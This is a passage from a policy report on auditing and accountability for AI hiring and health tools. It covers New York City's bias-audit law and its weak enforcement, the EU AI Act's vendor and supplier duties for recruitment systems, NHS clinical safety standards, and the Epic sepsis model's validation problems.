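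The law also doesn't address changes to the tool. It requires a new audit after a year, whether or not the vendor has rebuilt the product. When Gerchick and colleagues compared audits from 2023 and 2024, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed, because the reports lacked version numbers. They found no follow-up report for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of those employers may have stopped using the tool.

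### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, each for a particular tool and position. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This can be consistent with the 96% in the earlier study because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations). If only a few per cent of all ratios are low, about half of the audits can still include one. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

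Missing information about applicants is a bigger obstacle to interpreting these figures. Many applicants decline to state their sex or race, and the department prohibits auditors from inferring it. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded sex or race, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who did. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between two extremes:

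s ÷ (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Both figures assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper assumes that it selected them all. The city's worked example has 1,181 women, of whom 555 were selected, and 250 unknown applicants. The ratio for women is a reassuring 0.98 without the unknown applicants, but the formula gives a range of 0.81 to 1.17. For the 119 Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants, the range is 0.27 to 1.58, which is too wide to rule out much.

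Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits that gave enough information could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased, because the missing applicants' sex or race is unknown, but the calculation does undermine a confident claim that a tool passed. One auditor nevertheless awarded passes in audits that lacked sex or race data for the vast majority of applicants.

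Test data, which about 16% of the reports relied on, allowed even weaker audits. In some of these reports, the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random, so the audit contained no information about the tool. In another, the data gave every group the same selection rate. The department set no requirements for test data, so an audit of random scores may not have broken the rule.

The law has still produced public evidence on how these products treat different groups. Before 2023 there was hardly any, and federal officials would usually have needed a discrimination complaint to obtain it. By late 2024 at least 11 firms had carried out audits under the law, and researchers had a dataset of the results, including some that were unflattering to the companies posting them. Because employers had to publish the results, outsiders could discover random test data, duplicate results and missing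 applicants. They have no comparable way to check an internal audit like AstraZeneca's. Wright and colleagues think that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His staff interviewed officials, examined the department's procedures, made test calls and rechecked its reviews of companies. They judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

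The department relied on complaints, which the public could make through the city's 311 telephone line. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation. Complaints were extremely rare, and the department had not looked into why. Misdirected calls are part of the explanation, and applicants who never received a notice probably wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

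The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, though nobody has ruled on them. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The Comptroller attributed the difference to the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

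All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department therefore checked only employers that had already acknowledged the law, and none that had posted nothing. This approach gives employers another reason to post nothing, and it couldn't show how many were wrongly treating themselves as exempt.

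In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The first point carries little weight because the department had hardly looked for violations, although a missing audit doesn't prove one. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits, consult the technology office, and use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in its investigations. It declined to research why complaints were so few, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper's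 account of the main findings agrees with theirs.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively. The text of the law supports the Comptroller at least in part, because it lets the city go to court to correct any violation and does not require a complaint first.

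In 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), which covered the period of a City Council hearing on AI in October, said Levine's strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. The hiring law itself appears to be unchanged. The department's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists only the 2021 law,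 the rule and the guidance, with no amendment, but its wording about enforcement dates from before July 2023, so it may be out of date.

With more staff, the department could make null compliance less of a problem. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the department, unlike researchers, could require an employer with no published audit to say which tools it uses and how much weight it gives their scores. But an employer that answered fully could still show the department a pooled audit with a ratio of 1.00, and the rule would allow it.

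## The EU AI Act: who must prove compliance and what suppliers must hand over

Whereas New York City's law makes the employer responsible for the audit, the EU's AI Act puts most of the burden on the vendor, which must show that its recruitment tool meets the legal requirements before selling it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to specify further what the vendor's suppliers must provide to it. Unlike New York's law, the Act also reaches companies based elsewhere. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, confirms that the Act covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. But the rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of how well they work.

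### Duties along the chain

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example, so a tool that scores résumés is covered.

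Articles 9 to 15 require the provider of such a system, here the vendor, to manage risks, govern its data, write technical documentation, build in automatic record-keeping, explain the system to deployers, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents.

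The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants it is using the tool. If it notices a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities. An applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in a decision. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the tool.

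Model developers have had documentation duties since August 2025, whatever their customers build. They must prepare detailed documents for regulators and a shorter set for companies that integrate the model into their products. Developers of the most capable models must also manage systemic risk, and the Code of Practice's four internal responsibilities relate to this duty. These duties don't make a developer responsible for whether another company's recruitment tool treats applicants fairly. A developer that sells its own recruitment tool has the duties of both a model developer and a recruitment tool provider.

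A vendor can decide that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it does only minor work, such as preparing material for a human assessment. The vendor must document that decision and register the system, and national authorities can ask for the vendor's reasoning. This leaves a fuller record than in New York, where employers exempt themselves in private. A vendor whose tool scores applicants could not use the exemption, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk under the Act. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026 (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *AI Act Update*).

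### Who assesses the system, and who can inspect it

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider puts it through a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this itself. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that outside bodies may have to assess. Even for these, a provider that has fully applied the EU's official standards can choose to do the assessment itself.

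AI in regulated products goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. This often involves a notified body, an organisation designated by a government to assess products. The July amendment clarifies that adding AI does not by itself require a notified body. Where product law lets manufacturers that follow standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but they must also apply official standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

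Very few such standards exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out by then. A vendor assessing its own recruitment tool therefore has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is suitable. The procedure also doesn't require the assessors to be independent of the people who built the tool, so it might not qualify even as an internal audit under ISO's definition.

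Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, may later carry out an independent check. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they can demand full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets, as far as they need it. They can obtain source code only with a reasoned request, and only if other checks have failed to settle whether the system complies. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can request documents through the market surveillance authorities.

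These powers are much broader than an auditor's under New York's law. But a vendor that uses another company's model cannot hand over the training data, because it does not have it. In such cases, the 2024 text lets an authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model, but it gives vendors no equivalent option.

Supervision is also divided. If one corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises both. If a separate vendor makes the system, a national authority supervises the vendor while the AI Office supervises the model's developer. A national authority investigating a biased recruitment tool could therefore trace the fault to a model over which it has little direct power.

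### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 deals with what happens when responsibility moves along the chain. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, another company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
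- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system such as a chat assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer can therefore become a provider. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new one. The 2024 text already required it to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access. The July amendment added a list of what this includes, where relevant: technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing and validation.

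The list is an improvement because it covers failure modes, which customers often don't know about, and lets the new provider test the first provider's claims instead of accepting them. But a first provider that has never tested its product on job applications will have little to report about that use.

A first provider can also avoid the duty to cooperate and hand over documents by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppose an employer turns a general chat assistant into a tool for ranking applicants, in breach of the seller's terms. The employer becomes the provider, with all of a provider's duties, and has no right under this provision to the seller's help. It is reasonable not to make a seller support a use it prohibited. But if most sellers include this prohibition in their terms, the new list will rarely matter.

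### What component suppliers owe

A vendor that builds its own tool on a model, instead of adapting a finished system, relies mainly on a different part of Article 25. The vendor and its supplier must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act. The July amendment added AI models to the supplies that this requirement explicitly covers.

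Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Most developers who publish such a model for anyone to download do not have to prepare the standard documentation, but the Act still requires them to have a written agreement with any vendor that uses the model in a high-risk system, even though they may not know the vendor exists.

The Act lists minimum contents for a first provider but not for these agreements, and it states no way for suppliers to opt out. The vendor has to negotiate, as AstraZeneca would have had to with the supplier that would not show it the data. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms but had not published any by November 2026, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026).

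### Fines, guidance and dates

Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, puts the general fine for breaking the Act at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A vendor that fails to meet its own requirements clearly risks this fine. It is much less clear whether a supplier risks it by withholding what the vendor needs, because the 2024 text does not include Article 25 in the list of duties that carry the fine. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament negotiators wanted to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable.

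The final text includes the reference to AI models, but it is uncertain whether it includes the sanctions. None of the 47 recitals that explain the amending regulation mentions a fine for breaching Article 25, although recitals do not settle what a law contains. Member states also set penalties for infringements of the Act, so national law might penalise such breaches if the Act does not. At worst, a vendor could be fined for lacking evidence while the supplier that withheld it faced only a claim for breach of contract.

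Official guidance is also late. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), a news summary from December, lists responsibilities along the value chain among the subjects the Commission promised to cover. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot web page with a longer version of the list, adds substantial modification. Neither set of guidelines appears to have come out by early December 2026.

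There is still some time. These are the main dates after the July amendment:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | In force since 2 August 2025; the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

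Article 25 belongs to the postponed part of the Act, so a vendor preparing its assessment now cannot yet use it to demand anything.

Older systems are also exempt under some conditions. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one copy of a tool before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could escape assessment for as long as its design stays largely the same. Products built on language models change often, so their exemption may be short-lived, but it gives vendors a reason to describe their changes as insignificant.

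### Building a recruitment tool on another company's model

Punzi and colleagues examine how a vendor could gather the evidence it needs. Researchers in Pisa worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, some of whom are co-authors. They turned Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's list of contents for technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. Their example is a recruitment system that uses another company's language model without training it further. The system extracts information from résumés and job descriptions, converts it into a form a computer can compare, scores applicants and produces a shortlist for recruiters, who make the final decision.

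The researchers have designed the checklist but have not yet tested it with users or taken a real product through an assessment, so their study is better evidence of what the law requires than of what model developers refuse to supply.

A vendor can produce a good deal of evidence itself. It can state which features of a candidate it assumes will predict job performance, keep the prompts it sends to the model, and run ablation tests, in which it removes one element of a résumé at a time and records how the score changes. If removing employment dates closed a gap between men's and women's scores, career breaks would be a likely cause, and the vendor could change what the tool reads without knowing how the developer trained the model. But it would not know whether the next version of the model would infer career breaks from something else in the résumé.

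The vendor depends on its suppliers for other evidence. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) proposes what suppliers might share for several of these articles. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. The table combines these proposals with Punzi and colleagues' examples, and adds what a vendor might still lack if it uses a closed model, whose developer keeps the inner workings private.

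| Article | What the vendor can produce | What it may need from upstream | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Comparisons of scores across demographic and language groups, using simulated applicants | Risks the developer has identified, its safeguards and the scope of its tests | Hiring risks that the developer never tested for |
| 10: data governance | Sources, labels and representativeness of the test résumés | Content and quality of the training data, known gaps, results of bias tests | Detailed records of how the developer chose and processed the data |
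| 11: technical documentation | Prompts, how the tool computes a score, reasons for choosing each metric | The developer's summary of the model and how to integrate it | Detailed training methods and the reasons for design choices |
| 12: record-keeping | Logs of the tool's inputs and outputs, with alerts for unusual patterns | Logs that the developer or cloud host keeps | Logs that the host does not keep or will not share |
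| 13: information for deployers | Instructions on suitable résumé formats, languages tested and known limits | The model's known limitations | Limitations that appear only in a particular employer's use |
| 14: human oversight | Examples of how changing a résumé changes its score | Access to the model's internals, for some methods of explanation | A dependable account of why the model gave a particular score |
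| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy tests, version control, a fallback if the model fails | Performance data, vulnerabilities, notice of updates | Security details the developer withholds; the effects of unannounced updates |

Punzi and colleagues mark some evidence as available only with open models, including measures of how much each feature contributes to a score, benchmark results, and tests for faults after an update. But a vendor can also run benchmarks and test for faults on a closed model by sending it inputs. The greater advantage of an open model may be that the vendor can keep using the version it tested. An open model can still be hard to interpret, and its developer may not have published the training data.

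Developers already record much of the missing material in a detailed description of the model, the training process and the reasons for their main choices. The AI Office and national authorities can request this description, but vendors are entitled only to a less detailed subset. The voluntary Code of Practice has a standard form for this documentation, but Punzi and colleagues find that the form largely keeps to the same limits.

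How much this matters for Article 10 depends partly on how one reads the article, which sets quality requirements for training, validation and testing data. For systems that do not use techniques involving the training of models, the requirements apply only to testing data. The sample questions in Punzi and colleagues' checklist concern the vendor's testing data, whereas Schnurr expects suppliers to provide information on their training data as well. If Article 10 covers the developer's training data, a vendor can hardly prove compliance without the developer's help. Otherwise, the vendor can prove compliance alone, and the assessment of the recruitment tool may never cover the data used to train the model.

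New York's audits suffered from missing records of applicants' race and sex. The amended EU Act lets providers, and now deployers and model developers, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. Read literally, this means an employer that collects applicants' ethnicity on this basis can test the tool itself but cannot pass the records to the vendor. It probably could not pass them to an outside auditor either. The employer could still report its test results, but the vendor would have to trust them.

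An employer must give clear and meaningful reasons to an applicant who asks how the system contributed to a rejection. The employer relies on the vendor's instructions to do this, and the vendor relies on what the developer disclosed, so gaps in either eventually affect the applicant.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A conformity assessment describes the system at one moment, so the provider must repeat it after a substantial modification. This is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes the change becomes the provider of the modified system. The Commission's general guide to product rules lets manufacturers reuse tests and documents for aspects that a change does not affect. This saves work, but a similar approach failed to capture cumulative effects in the 737 MAX.

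Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the clearest case, the personnel department starts using the tool for promotions, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated it. If so, the retailer would have to do its own assessment.

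Smaller changes are harder to classify, and Schnurr leaves the question open. If the retailer uses the unmodified tool for every job it advertises, that seems better read as a new purpose, although one could argue that the purpose is the same because the retailer is still recruiting. The vendor assessed the tool against a competency profile for shop workers, and a score that predicts success on a till is of little use for judging an applicant to the accounts department.

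Retraining on the latest 12 months of applications may shift accuracy between demographic groups, even though it looks like routine maintenance. The Act exempts changes that the provider of a continuously learning system determined in advance and documented. A vendor could use this exemption sensibly by stating how often the tool will be retrained, on what kind of data, and how much results for any group may change before someone must reassess it. Stating only that the tool "will be retrained periodically" should not be enough, because that sets no limit on how much the results may change.

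New scoring weights are harder to classify because the retailer changes them through controls that the vendor supplied. The vendor evidently foresaw that customers would use the controls, but it may not have tested every setting. Lowering the cut-off for interviews, or giving more weight to uninterrupted employment, could change who gets through without any change to the code. The safest solution is for the vendor to test a range of settings and block the rest, because otherwise a personnel manager could make the retailer a provider by changing a setting, probably without realising it.

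A vendor may also replace the tool's underlying language model with a newer version, markedly changing the tool's accuracy. Because vendors expect to make such changes, they could describe almost any replacement as planned, but they cannot foresee how a model that does not yet exist will score applicants. A vendor can specify in advance the tests that any replacement must pass, including tests for bias, and treat a failure as a reason to reassess or not to switch. This works only if the vendor knows about the change. When a developer updates a model that customers access over the internet, the vendor needs notice and, ideally, a period with access to both versions. The written agreement between them is the obvious place to secure this.

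A system's purpose can change without any noticeable modification to the system. An employer might license a general assistant for all its staff, and recruiters might start using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. Schnurr finds it unclear when this use gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers, but a high one would let them rank applicants with a system that nobody had assessed for that purpose.

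The first assessment matters so much in all these cases that vendors must decide how broadly to write it. A broad assessment costs more at the start but avoids repeated assessments later. It could also be used to approve changes that nobody has properly examined, so limits on performance are more useful than general descriptions of future updates.

Schnurr suggests that the AI Office might require periodic checks on whether many small changes together amount to a substantial one. These checks would address cumulative effects, at some extra cost, but would not by themselves catch problems that spread between products. In Schnurr's example of four linked hospital systems, an acceptable update to one may disrupt the others. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the provider could go on believing that it was responsible for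 a tool that a customer had substantially changed.

### How much suppliers should disclose

Punzi and colleagues argue for wider disclosure because the vendor is legally responsible for the assessment but has less information, technical expertise and bargaining power than the developer. They think access to the kind of detail that regulators can request would help vendors choose the measures they need to comply. They accept that protecting trade secrets can be proportionate, but point out that every restriction leaves the vendor with less evidence for a claim it has to defend.

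Schnurr also thinks vendors need their suppliers' help, but worries more about the possible drawbacks. Source code, model weights and internal documents may be trade secrets, and even performance data can be commercially sensitive. Details of security weaknesses could help attackers. A supplier with many customers might receive many broad requests, which would be expensive to answer and could delay the legitimate ones. Some suppliers might respond by refusing to serve high-risk fields, including medicine, where AI could do considerable good. Duties meant for high-risk systems might also spread to ordinary digital services, such as a search engine that an AI agent uses.

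Both sides have an interest in the outcome, though their arguments should be judged on their merits. Intesa Sanpaolo would benefit from wider disclosure if it built such a system. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the CERRE series that includes both of Schnurr's papers. These companies are subject to the Act and may have to fulfil the suppliers' duties that Schnurr describes more cautiously, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the contents.

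Schnurr would keep the burden proportionate by limiting a vendor's requests to information it needs for a specific legal obligation, while allowing more extensive requests when a component strongly influences the system's risks. A recruitment vendor could therefore ask for a lot, since the language model largely determines the score. At a minimum, Schnurr says, the supplier should provide any information that is relevant to compliance and that the vendor cannot reasonably obtain itself. This rule is sensible, and probably stricter than many suppliers would like.

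Schnurr's proposal to limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system is less convincing, because vendors often reach a model through a cloud company and have no contract with the model's developer. Schnurr would have each company pass information to the next, with the cloud company getting what it needs from the developer. This is more practical than asking a vendor to track down every supplier, but Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 barely addresses those earlier contracts. If the cloud company never negotiated for a list of failure modes, it has none to pass on. Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew of it and had accepted it. This would add to these agreements an opt-out that the text does not contain.

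The cost objection is strongest against answering hundreds of customers individually. It is much weaker for material a developer can prepare once, such as a list of known failures, bias test results and a notice before each model change. These are also among the most useful things for a recruitment vendor. Detailed training methods would probably help less. Bias in hiring depends heavily on how a tool uses the model, so a vendor will usually learn more by testing its own tool.

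Trade secrets need not rule out disclosure either. Article 25's clause protecting them refers to the duties of first providers but not to the written agreements with component suppliers. That omission is unlikely to give vendors a right to secrets, since the recitals and general law still protect them, but suppliers can share much of what vendors need under a confidentiality agreement. For the most sensitive material, Schnurr suggests disclosure to a regulator or to a trusted third party that would verify it. Article 25 currently provides for neither. The parties could arrange third-party verification by contract, but sending evidence to a regulator instead of the vendor would need official guidance on when that fulfils the supplier's duty. In either case, the vendor would be relying on someone else's check of evidence it had never seen, and would need to know at least which version of the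 model the check covered and what the checker had tested.

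## Hospitals: supplier and user each make a safety case

The EU's rules leave most of the proof to the vendor. In England, the National Health Service (NHS) requires the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that uses it to each argue that it is safe enough for patients. Manufacturers follow the Data Coordination Board's standard DCB0129, while hospitals and other care organisations follow DCB0160. Both standards date from 2009, so there is a record of how well they work. They cover health software with or without AI.

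### Two safety cases for one product

The supplier and the hospital each have a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, who carries out the assessment. The officer keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the product could harm a patient, their causes, a rating for each risk and the controls that reduce it. The safety case is all the evidence that these controls are enough, and a safety case report summarises it.

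Suppose a company sells a ward alarm that monitors patients' vital signs and alerts nurses when a patient gets worse. One hazard is that the alarm stays silent because a sensor has lost its connection. The manufacturer can make the screen show a warning when readings stop, but it cannot make nurses look at the screen or continue their rounds, so it passes responsibility for that to the hospital. Guidance from the NHS's AI and Digital Regulations Service calls this a transferred risk control, and the hospital has to check the manufacturer's report for such controls and put them into practice.

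According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering a product can request the manufacturer's documentation and should receive it. The hospital then documents its own hazards, such as a wing with poor wireless coverage or agency nurses who have never used the alarm. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that deploys the product needs its own. The hospital's case has to cover the product's launch, updates and eventual withdrawal. The manufacturer has to keep managing risks when it changes the product or customers report incidents.

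This division is sensible because each side assesses what it can see. It also gives the hospital a standard set of evidence to expect from the vendor, which New York's employers lack. But both safety officers work for organisations with an interest in the outcome. Oskrochi and colleagues, who have experience of this work, say the officers typically get 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it through online modules, and that the standards include no way to audit the quality of a safety case. Under this arrangement, a company that supplies an AI model to the manufacturer makes no safety case, so the manufacturer has to account for the model's faults.

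### Most products have neither

Nobody monitors compliance centrally. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues used freedom of information law, which obliges public bodies to answer questions, to ask 239 NHS organisations how many digital health products they used and how many of those had each type of safety case report. By June, 204 had replied, although 25 of those gave no figures. Thirty-six organisations initially claimed an exemption, but 13 of them answered after the researchers challenged it. Researchers in New York had no such legal power over employers that published nothing.

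The organisations reported 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

| Safety case reports on file | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both manufacturer's and user's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| User's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations answered only some of the questions. The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its products, well above the overall 17.3%, so organisations with a lot of software seem to have done worse.

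These figures don't show how many products are dangerous, and they don't separate AI from other software. The organisations also reported on themselves and disagreed about what to count. Some hospital trusts listed three products and others more than 1,000, and one respondent thought only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records) were in scope. Anything an organisation left off its list probably had no safety case either, so the true share of products with one may be lower. Having a safety case on file also doesn't guarantee that the product was properly assessed. Oskrochi and colleagues know of safety cases that were barely altered templates, that nobody updated after the software changed, or that one organisation had copied from another without adapting them.

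One organisation replied that it did not ask for the manufacturer's safety case when buying software, saying that suppliers should provide it by default, and that it did not record whether they had. Another replied that it reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or during further development. The researchers think it highly unlikely that any system installed since 2012 has gone without updates, which should have prompted a review. If they are right, many updates have gone live without anyone reassessing the risk.

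Compliance is possible, at least on paper. Thirteen organisations reported having both safety cases for every product they used, and the largest of them had 50, about as many as the median hospital trust.

The duty is also weaker than it first appears. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, care organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions of both standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow NHS England to make a standard binding on both care organisations and IT suppliers, and it will probably use these powers when it revises the two standards.

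That revision is under way. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and other experts. All of them wanted clinical risk management to stay mandatory, and they consistently found the means of ensuring compliance too weak. They also said the standards lacked provisions on AI governance, complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations, and that monitoring after launch needed strengthening. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The trade outlet HTN reports that the survey asked whether to adopt other standards instead, although the focus groups had found no adequate substitute. The revised standards did not appear to be out by early December.

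Medical devices that use AI also come under a separate regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). It published the recommendations of its *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 in October. National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing* lists monitoring of AI devices throughout their life among the resulting changes.

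### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital might reasonably ask why it should repeat the manufacturer's work. The best-known answer comes from the United States, where the English standards don't apply. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

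Such models are usually judged by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays, and found an AUC of 0.63. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reported at the time that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

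Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients or hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point may count as a success without telling anyone anything new. A hospital could not have seen either problem from Epic's AUC alone.

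Michigan's result didn't show how well the model would work at other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests in which the same model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), hospitals train it on their own records, using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new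 version, so this time its figures were in line with the study's.

Even so, no single setting suited all four. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the cut-off that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the cut-off had to be 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off. At the cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

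Some of the variation came from the hospitals' routines. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, compared with about 10% at Emory. The model offered no usable warning for these patients. Laboratory speed depends on the hospital, so the manufacturer's testing would not reveal it.

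All four sites in the 2026 study had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips this step. The researchers also did not measure whether alerts saved lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version of the model, according to Epic.

An English hospital could write a DCB0160 safety case for such a model without discovering any of this. It could enter "the model misses a case" in its hazard log, name clinical vigilance as the control, and never count the cases the model missed. For a predictive tool, the hospital's safety case needs results from its own patients.

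### An update that alters a system nobody touched

Local testing still examines one product at a time, but hospitals connect products to each other. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses four linked systems from different vendors for its surgical patients.

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical risk score | Estimates the risk of death or major complications within 30 days | Nothing |
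| Anaesthesia adviser | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | The risk score, so that it treats high-risk patients more cautiously |
| Ward alarm | Warns nurses when a patient deteriorates after surgery | The patient's risk class; high-risk patients get tighter alert thresholds |
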